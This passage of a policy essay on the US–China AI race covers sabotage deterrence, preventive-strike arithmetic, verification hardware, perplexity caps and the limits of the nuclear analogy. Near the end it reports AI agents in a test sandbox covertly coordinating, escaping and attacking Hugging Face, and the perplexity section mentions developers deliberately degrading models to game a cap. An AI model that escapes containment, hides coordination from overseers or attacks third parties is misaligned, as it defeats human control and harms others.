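This example only partly helps their case, because a national blackout would be obvious to everyone. MIRI's example of Taiwan is similar. The United States is deliberately vague about how it would respond to a large-scale Chinese attack on the island, but nobody would doubt that one had begun. Automating research has no such clear starting point. If a laboratory's staff go from approving every experiment to approving one in ten, and later one in a hundred, an outsider may see no change. A threat might therefore deter blatant recursion but still leave both sides guessing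 about anything less obvious.

### Whether sabotage only buys time

Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. The state would lose its programme whether it halted the work itself or a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on.

A numerical example shows when this objection works. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign illustrative values to a race between two states. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If we add that sabotage leaves a racing state with 0, a state's best choice depends on its rival. When the rival holds back, a state gets 3 by holding back too, so racing is better only if its chance of escaping sabotage is above three in four. When the rival races, a state that holds back gets 0, the same as if it raced and was sabotaged, so it loses nothing by racing.

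On these numbers, the objection holds when a state expects its rival to keep racing but is much weaker when it expects the rival to stop. The state also has to believe that, if it stops, its rival will spare its ordinary AI industry. MAIM allows a state that stops to keep that industry, because the threat applies only to bids for dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can help even against a state that won't stop. Threatening sabotage if the state starts a recursion might push it towards less risky methods. The state would also have to spend money on protection instead of research. If it refused all talks and hardened its project against sabotage, other states would know what it intended.

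It is unclear whether sabotage could cause a long delay. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that cyberattacks and hitting a few very large targets would be enough. But wrecking a data centre doesn't destroy what its researchers know, or copies of the model weights stored elsewhere. The developer might rebuild somewhere less visible, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Israel bombed Osirak.

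### Closing windows and preventive strikes

A state is most tempted to launch a preventive strike when it thinks it can stop a rival now but not later. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project will let the rival dominate it. It counts domination as a loss of 100 and the consequences of attacking, including retaliation, as a loss of 20. An attack now would have an 80 per cent chance of stopping the project.

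If the government does nothing, its expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. If it attacks now, it loses 20 for certain, plus another 100 if the project is dangerous and the attack fails, so its expected loss is 20 + (0.3 × 0.2 × 100), or 26. It could also wait until it knows whether the project is dangerous and attack only if it is. As long as an attack would still work 80 per cent of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (20 + 0.2 × 100), or 12, which makes it easily the best choice.

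If the rival is moving the project into a hardened site where an attack would work only 20 per cent of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (20 + 80), or 30. Attacking at once then becomes the best choice, even though the government has learned nothing new about the project. If the government expected a slightly worse response, and put the loss from attacking at 25, it would do better to leave the project alone.

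The example shows why Hendrycks and colleagues oppose hardening, since a worried rival can afford to wait while projects remain exposed. But a project that was well protected from the start would not prompt a rushed attack either, so the dangerous period is the move from exposure to protection. With a 20 per cent chance of success, attacking at once would bring an expected loss of 44, compared with 30 for doing nothing.

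Several of the RAND critics prefer protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI industry resilient so that an attack would gain little. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.) Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend parts of the industry and have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI progress. These measures might work well once in place, but setting them up could create the kind of closing window for attack that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

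A state's belief that its window to act is closing can be dangerous even if it is wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead. They also warn that a state may enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival has compromised its computers. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a country's missile submarines and leave it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, but Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear can make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

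In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. MAIM is mainly about a state that is behind attacking the one ahead, which on their account is the less likely case. A later RAND version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, finds the risk highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further when they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops AGI first.

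Mazarr finds no sign that American or Chinese leaders currently think this way. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would justify an attack. Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a long, ambiguous period before AGI increases the risk of miscalculation.

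### How enforcement can escalate

Rehman and colleagues worry most that MAIM would commit both countries to starting a war over ambiguous evidence, creating what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja blame the AI race itself for the danger. They say that rational states that do not cooperate will escalate even without MAIM, and that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. A known escalation ladder would at least give states other steps to take before war.

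The ladder works only if both sides interpret each step the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja say that when other communication fails, a state can use an early act of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. But in a crisis the rival may take the sabotage for the start of a larger attack. Sabotage that cut the power to a data centre might also cut off a nearby hospital, and the rival would then be responding to civilian deaths, even if the saboteur's aims were limited.

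Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if defenders learned to stop cyber sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile attack and become unstable. A state would then have to choose between giving up its threat and bombing a nuclear-armed country.

Milder forms of enforcement carry some of the same risk. Blocking a rival's chip supply kills nobody, but a rival that believes falling behind in AI threatens its survival may respond as it would to an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists destroying chip supply chains among the more extreme forms of sabotage. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, so an attack on them could turn a dispute about AI into a war over the island.

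### Wargames and formal models

Wargames give some idea of how people behave in such a race. In Intelligence Rising, which Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes, each player plays a key actor, typically in one of four teams that include the US and Chinese governments. In the game, governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The game's developers also found that cutting chip supplies slowed progress without stopping it and made relations less stable. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites similar behaviour in a wargame as evidence that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. But players risk nothing by starting an imaginary war, so the games are better evidence of how a war could begin than of how likely one is.

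According to Girven, RAND ran a larger set of exercises, in which policymakers, researchers and industry leaders took part in 52 two-hour sessions over about a year, each using one of nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in one scenario, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have required skipping the government's usual procedures. This fits the RAND finding that beliefs about AGI strongly affect the risk of attack, but these were recommendations made in an exercise, and real officials would face much more resistance.

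A 2025 RAND model represents the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may do better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. Cooperation becomes possible if the countries judge that the risks of accelerating outweigh the advantage of being first.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason why fear of catastrophe may not slow a race. In its model, "preemption" means deploying first, not attacking. Each developer compares the value of winning with the value of losing. If a catastrophe would harm both developers equally, the risk lowers both values by the same amount, so the advantage of winning doesn't change. For example, if winning is worth 10 and losing is worth 1, the advantage of winning is 9. A shared expected harm of 20 lowers these values to −10 and −19, but the advantage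 is still 9. Both developers therefore keep racing towards an outcome that is bad for each of them. This result depends on the catastrophe being equally likely whoever wins, so it may not apply to a developer that believes its rival would be much more careless.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game where each can sabotage the other. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but when they play once, the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. This supports the prediction behind MAIM more than the proposal itself, because the states in the model carry out sabotage, whereas deterrence succeeds only if they don't have to. The rivalry becomes less stable when Root adds AI-designed "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes. It also becomes less stable when the countries play repeatedly, even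 though repetition often makes cooperation easier in game theory. The prospects improve only when Root includes the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation, which threaten both countries and could give them a reason to cooperate.

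## The case for agreed limits that each side can verify

Hendrycks and Khoja regard threats of sabotage as a stopgap until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Supporters of verified limits want to start building that arrangement now. They argue that each great power keeps racing partly because it can't tell whether the other would stop, and that both would accept limits if each could check that the other was complying.

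Each side could send inspectors into the other's data centres, but an inspector who can confirm that a developer isn't training a forbidden model may also learn how it trains the permitted ones. Each side therefore needs to provide evidence of restraint without exposing its secrets. According to Lawfare, cryptographers have spent decades on methods that could help. One side runs an agreed program on its private data and proves to the other that it ran the right program on the right data, revealing only the result.

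The idea has support in the industry. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### What a leading state could promise

In *Part III* of a series of reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider what a state could promise rivals that fear its AI. One possibility is a balance-of-power guarantee, which would keep any major state from getting far ahead of the others. States could cap the size of models or the compute used in each training run. However, a state with more chips could still gain an advantage by using them to run AI researchers that find better algorithms, which get more from the same compute. A cap on the total number of chips in data centres would reduce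 that advantage.

States could also share access to their best models or give each other a veto. For example, each side's chips might stop working unless the other side regularly renewed their licences. Neither would expect to use the veto often, but the side that was behind could use it to bargain for a slower pace or a share of the technology. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive form of MAIM.

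The other possibility is a sovereignty guarantee, which would let the leader keep its lead but not use it to threaten other states' independence. Above all, the leader would have to leave their nuclear deterrents intact. It could renounce advanced missile defence, as the superpowers largely did in the ABM Treaty. Renouncing weapons that nobody has thought of yet is much harder, because outsiders would have to monitor the leader's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring could become possible if AI systems on monitored chips did most of the research, but they expect it to be difficult and intrusive.

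A leading state would much prefer to offer a sovereignty guarantee than a balance of power, because it would give up less. A state that is behind has good reason to hold out for a balance of power. If it accepts a sovereignty guarantee and an unforeseen weapon appears ten years later, it will be poorer and less advanced than its rival and have less to bargain with. Negotiations could therefore fail over which promise to make, even if both sides trusted the method of checking it.

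### How the hardware would work

The proposed device combines an AI chip with a smaller chip, called a guarantee processor, inside an enclosure that disables the device if someone tampers with it. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's activity and produces statements about it that outsiders can verify.

Suppose two states agree to limit the compute used in any training run and to test every large model for dangerous abilities. When a developer finishes a run, the guarantee processors could certify that the run stayed under the limit and that the model passed the tests. The rival state would not need to learn the exact amount of compute, the test scores or anything about the model's design. The processors could also certify whether the developer used a particular type of data, roughly where the chips are, and some facts about later stages of training.

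The hardware could not certify what someone intends to do with the results of a computation. A model that searches a computer system for flaws does the same computation whether its user plans to repair them or exploit them. Aarne and Petrie therefore don't expect the hardware to prevent misuse by itself. It is better suited to limits on training, because those limits concern the computation itself.

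States could use the devices only for verification, or also to enforce rules on what the chips can run. With verification alone, a state can stop providing statements at any time, and the others have to respond by other means, such as abandoning their own limits. Enforcement would make a sudden exit harder, because the chips would not run a forbidden computation and changing the rules would require digital signatures from all or most member states. A country that makes its own chips could still leave by producing ones without the device, but this would take time, during which the others could react.

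Enforcement would require a program that recognises dangerous computations, which would be hard to write because even AI developers don't fully understand what they are building. Worse, if one state found a flaw that freed its chips from the rules and then refused to sign the repair, it could become the only state the rules did not bind.

### Defeating the hardware, and catching those who try

A state could hide a weakness in the design, corrupt the factory, tamper with devices in a known data centre or move them to a secret one. It could also avoid the devices by stockpiling ordinary chips. Fear of hidden weaknesses is reasonable, as people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could guard against them by supplying its own guarantee processor. Both processors would do the same work, and the device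 would lock if their outputs differed. The device could also have nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.

Factories would have cameras and resident observers from each bloc, and testers would take apart a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000. If a state slips *n* compromised devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This is 0.1 per cent for a single device, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99.99 per cent for 10,000.

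Sampling protects well against a state that wants to train a forbidden model, because training one takes thousands of chips. It offers almost no protection against a state that wants to steal a permitted model, since one compromised device may be enough to extract the weights, as Aarne and Petrie note. They would rely on other measures against theft, such as assigning devices to buyers at random so that a spy can't predict where a compromised device will go.

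Inspectors would keep checking the devices after they left the factory. An international body would register advanced chips, data centres, chip factories and some of the machines that make chips, and visit a random selection. Inspectors at a data centre would check that the registered devices were still there, that nobody had opened them, and that the building held no large unregistered cluster. Between visits, tamper-resistant cameras could watch the equipment without recording what it computed. The devices could also log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain any gaps.

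The millions of ordinary chips already in use are a harder problem. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by the recall and conversion of some of the chips. They would probably exempt gaming chips, since a state that collected enough of them to matter would likely attract attention. The whole system remains a proposal, though existing security chips perform some of its functions for commercial customers.

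### "Chips for Peace"

States also need a reason to join a verifiable agreement. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", tries to provide one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises its three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to reduce its risks, share its benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to states that stay out. The second and third commitments are the incentives to join.

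Such a club might work well with a country that can't make advanced chips and doesn't expect to. China is building its own chip industry, so to join it would have to believe that membership was worth more than independence. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of technologically advanced states could deepen the divide between them and everyone else, as critics say of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

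The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a discouraging precedent. The United States offered to place dangerous nuclear work under an international body, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. On their account, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. They think agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean.

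### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes need to send inspectors to the other's territory. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, and the two countries went on to carry out more than a thousand.

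According to Daley, each number of inspections, whether three or seven, was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. No scientist had calculated that three were too few or that seven were enough. Inspections gave assurance but also gave the other side a chance to spy.

Demanding near-certain detection can prevent a useful agreement. Suppose a country needs five secret tests to develop a useful new warhead, and inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of detecting each one. Their chance of detecting at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If fewer inspections reduce the chance per test to 20 per cent, it is still 67 per cent. Either arrangement might deter a government that feared exposure. If negotiators insist on a 99 per cent chance of detecting every single test, and the other side refuses the inspections this would take, there is no treaty and both countries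 can test as often as they like. A government should compare an imperfect agreement with the likely outcome of having none.

This reasoning is weaker if one violation is enough to win. A few extra warheads would have changed little between two countries that could already destroy each other, but a hidden training run might matter a great deal if it led to a lasting monopoly on superintelligence. Daley accepts that, in this case, the state in the lead would have little reason to join.

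He therefore examines a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. Neither would have to stop training, but both would get warning of the other's large runs, which is useful if each expects the other to keep advancing and doubts that a small lead would last. A jointly run technical office would compare the chips' records with an inventory and ask for access if the two didn't match. The two states would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

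Even this agreement would expose some secrets. Once a model was released, a rival could use records of how long its training run took and how many chips it used to help work out how efficient the developer's methods were. Daley draws on research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures one side can reveal weaknesses in the other. He thinks AI makes this problem worse because better analysis helps inspectors detect cheating but also lets them infer more from the same records, so the inspected state will want to hand over less. Opponents of the deal in the inspecting state can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

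Hardware that certified only compliance would reduce this leakage, but politics may still be the larger obstacle. The Center for Humane Technology has argued that verification technology was largely what made nuclear agreements possible. *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that technology limited nuclear verification but that the main obstacles were political, both at home and abroad. The 1963 talks support the essay's view, because the two governments were only four inspections apart, though better instruments would have helped.

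Panda also warns against confusing two kinds of checking when borrowing from nuclear history. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a country is diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under arms control treaties, states check whether a rival is keeping to limits on weapons that both sides admit to having. Some of those treaties allowed very intrusive inspections, while others rely on remote sensors. Monitoring how companies use their chips resembles the agency's work, while verifying a limit on two governments' most advanced models resembles arms control. Arms control has no standard method of verification, so the parties have to negotiate one each time.

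### Choosing what to limit

A limit has to apply to something that inspectors can measure and that tracks the danger. Compute is the easiest to measure, since it depends on chips and electricity, but it tracks the danger loosely. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration had set that figure in 2023 as the threshold for reporting a training run, so a limit at the same level would not have covered those models. Tests of what a model can do track the danger better, but a developer could train a model to do badly on them.

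Another proposal is to set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for this in November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. For the first limit, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. They suggest using perplexity as a yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next small piece of text on average, with lower scores meaning better prediction.

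In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wants developers to agree on a perplexity level that their models will not go below until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, rather than from the later methods used to draw out its abilities. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further leaps at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

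In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the disclosure and published Anthropic's own figures, but he doubted that the measure could serve as a limit by itself. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model by rewarding it for good answers. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, gives the comparison he used. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

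| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower means better prediction) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the much more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Badly designed rewards can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing the task, so the limit might worsen one of the problems it is meant to contain.

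Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies train on different data and cut text into different pieces, which changes their scores. Developers normally want a low score, but a cap would give them a reason to make a model appear worse at predicting text than it is. A guarantee processor could certify the score on an agreed text, but it might not detect that the developer had deliberately made the model worse at predicting that text.

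A limit could slow progress even if developers could partly work around it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight models with the same underlying perplexity. Their capability scores rose over time at about half the rate of the best open-weight models (plausibly 35 to 75 per cent). If the same held for leading closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly if the limit left other kinds of training as the only way to improve.

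Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that, according to IT之家, includes capability tests after all training is finished, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build the next one. These would probably catch more than perplexity alone. But an American company can accept resident auditors much more easily than China can accept American ones. Rival governments may allow only a measure that reveals less, even if it is also less accurate.

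### Secret projects and better algorithms

Sceptics doubt that any inspection system could catch a determined cheat. A government could build a hidden data centre and pressure its companies to falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie concede that nobody could rule out such a site. They reply that a few large companies hold most advanced chips, so a census could account for nearly all of them, and that intelligence agencies would look for unexplained buildings and AI researchers who suddenly changed their habits.

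The more chips go missing for ordinary reasons, the more a government could divert without being noticed. If a country has 5 million registered chips and loses track of 1 per cent of them each year, its government could move 50,000 to a secret cluster and blame bad bookkeeping. If the usual loss is 0.01 per cent, only 500 could disappear without raising suspicion. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have owners send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction. They add that a company could hardly sell a secretly trained model without revealing that it exists. An army, however, could use such a model without telling anyone.

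The other objection is that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a dangerous model needs, until a cheat can train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same algorithms improve larger models. Whoever has the most compute should therefore stay ahead and can use that lead to build defences, so an agreement needs to cover only the most advanced models at any given time.

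That is a fair answer to a government that fears being overtaken, but it doesn't help with an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as designing a pathogen. Toner distinguishes her two targets in this way. States could lower the thresholds as algorithms improved, and Aarne and Petrie expect them to renegotiate continually, but they could disagree over each new threshold as they did in 1963.

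The United States might also be able to slow down without an agreement. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. This weakens the case that verification must come first, at least for a modest slowdown. But a slowdown without an agreement would not reassure China about what the United States might do with its lead.

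### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have agreed to talk about AI, but not to limit or verify anything. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported that the September summit, where Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel, produced no major breakthroughs. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and the US has meanwhile tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres.

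War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the September measures as confidence-building, meaning voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, which American leaders used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. According to the article, there is little interest in real arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and great powers are reluctant to restrict a technology whose military value they can't yet judge.

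Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four aims: that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft international standards for discussion. Leaders would sign the compact in November 2027, which Burnham admits is too long to wait before acting. President Trump may not sign. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September he dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong and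 smart president.

Panda and McKeon advise experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The history of limits on nuclear testing is somewhat encouraging. In 1988, 25 years after the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, American and Soviet scientists visited each other's test sites and measured underground explosions together. Two years later, their governments brought into force a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit the size of such explosions.

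## The case against using nuclear weapons as the model

The proposals to deny AI to others, deter rivals and verify limits all borrow from nuclear history. Some specialists in nuclear policy think governments borrow too much. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026), who work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, discussed why leading figures in AI so often compare it to nuclear weapons. They had already criticised the comparison in an essay for Foreign Affairs that September.

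Amodei recommends a history of the atomic bomb to Anthropic's staff and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) cites American officials: in 2024 a commission that reports to Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

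LaRoche and Panda claim that nuclear control was messier and luckier than its admirers think, and that AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that make it harder to govern. Either claim could be true without the other. If nuclear control succeeded by luck, it would be a poor model even for a technology exactly like nuclear weapons, and a design that worked for nuclear weapons might still fail for AI.

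### How much nuclear control owed to luck

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine have them today. LaRoche and Panda doubt that treaties and inspectors deserve most of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes because the United States offered them protection and access to its markets, and threatened to end military support if they continued. Sweden and Switzerland abandoned theirs because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies and turning towards regional cooperation. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could do little to stop determined states that were able to withstand pressure, such as Pakistan and North Korea. China and France, two of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, joined only in 1992.

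Luck also helped to prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American planners prepared an invasion without knowing about all the Soviet nuclear weapons on the island. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it carried nuclear weapons.

These episodes weaken the case for deterrence more than the case for agreements, because they show how easily a threat can fail even when both sides understand it. If a rivalry produced 20 crises, each with a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war would be 36 per cent. If hotlines and treaties prevented half of those crises, the chance would rise to 60 per cent, though the two countries would still need luck. The treaty may also have made American pressure on allies more effective by giving the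 United States a rule to enforce.

Szilard wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed in August 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Gibbons recounts that Einstein later called signing it his biggest regret. Germany never got close to a bomb, and the Manhattan Project continued after Allied investigators found this out in late 1944. A government that starts a crash AI programme because it fears a rival's could also be wrong about how close the rival is, and find its own programme just as hard to stop.

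### Models that anyone can copy

Governments can track nuclear material much more easily than the components of AI. If a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, which inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb, careful accounting can reveal that it is missing. Copying model weights leaves the original file in place. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the Foreign Affairs essay, puts this difference first.

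Copying makes it harder to deny others a model once it exists, and very hard to verify who has one. It weakens controls on the chips that developers need for training much less. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, concede that releasing weights has no nuclear parallel and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They still favour chip controls, for much the same reasons as Hendrycks and colleagues. Threats of sabotage also remain somewhat effective, but mainly while a model is in training and there are no finished weights to copy.

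### Private companies in the lead

States designed and built nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control, whereas most advanced AI is built by private companies with strong commercial reasons to move faster than regulators. This difference makes deterrence and agreements between states harder. The governments that signed the ABM Treaty owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but a government can't reliably promise restraint on behalf of AI companies it doesn't control.

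Gibbons recounts a dispute in the United States in which Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract over its concerns about the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the courts found that label unlawful. A government that can't agree with its own supplier on how the military may use a model will struggle to reassure a rival about that use.

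Gibbons accepts part of the comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors.

Private ownership does less to weaken denial. A government can license companies, inspect them and order them to withhold a model, as the Commerce Department showed with Anthropic in June 2026. Whether a technology is privately owned also depends partly on government policy. The United States made nuclear technology a government monopoly in 1946 and let companies run reactors under licence from 1954. Making AI a government monopoly would be far more disruptive, because AI companies already have customers throughout the economy.

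### Uses in every industry

Nuclear technology has relatively few civilian uses, while AI is spreading into almost every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives this difference as its main reason for calling the comparison conceptually flawed.

Because AI has more uses than nuclear technology, denying access to it does more harm. A country without reactors can burn gas, but a company without capable AI may have no good substitute. The range of uses also makes it harder to verify what a programme is for. Nuclear inspectors can measure enrichment, which is usually 3 to 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons, but the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. Inspectors could still verify limits that apply whatever the purpose, such as a cap on the size of training runs. Hickey, another author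 in Hatz's review, draws on a 1987 treaty that banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. He argues that states should first make restricted AI systems technically easier to tell from permitted ones.

A state that carries out a threat to sabotage a rival's data centre may also do more damage than it intended, because the rival's hospitals and banks may depend on the same data centre. This makes the threat less credible when it comes from a cautious government, and it raises the danger if a reckless government carries it out.

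Offering states access to technology in return for restraint may work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Many states had little use for the civilian nuclear technology that the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered them. Access to advanced AI would be worth much more to most countries, which strengthens the case for proposals such as Chips for Peace.

### Harm through other people's hands

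A nuclear weapon kills the people its owner aims it at, but most of the harm that Gibbons fears from AI would come later, when some of a model's many users used it maliciously. A threat of retaliation can do little to prevent this, since the attacker may be anonymous and the developer may never have wanted the attack. Agreed limits on training would not prevent it either, because a criminal could misuse a permitted model even if two governments kept to every limit. This difference from nuclear weapons does not weaken the case for denying dangerous capabilities to criminals, and it strengthens the case for better defences.

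*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, objects to comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack. It proposes nuclear winter as a better analogy, in which smoke from burning cities would cool the climate and harm would spread in complex and uncertain ways. On this view, governments should worry less about a single decisive attack and more about failures that spread from one system to the next.

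AI agents can also do harm that nobody ordered. In her War on the Rocks article, Gibbons contrasts this with "surety", the American military's term for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. Her example is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised themselves into teams. Although the designers had thought it impossible, the agents then escaped and attacked Hugging Face to get information they needed for their task.

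An AI model, unlike a nuclear warhead, might try to escape. Denial by locking models up is therefore less secure than the nuclear precedent suggests, because the security measures have to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. Accidental escalation is also a danger. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese bank without being told to, Beijing might not believe that no one had sent them.

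### No event like Hiroshima

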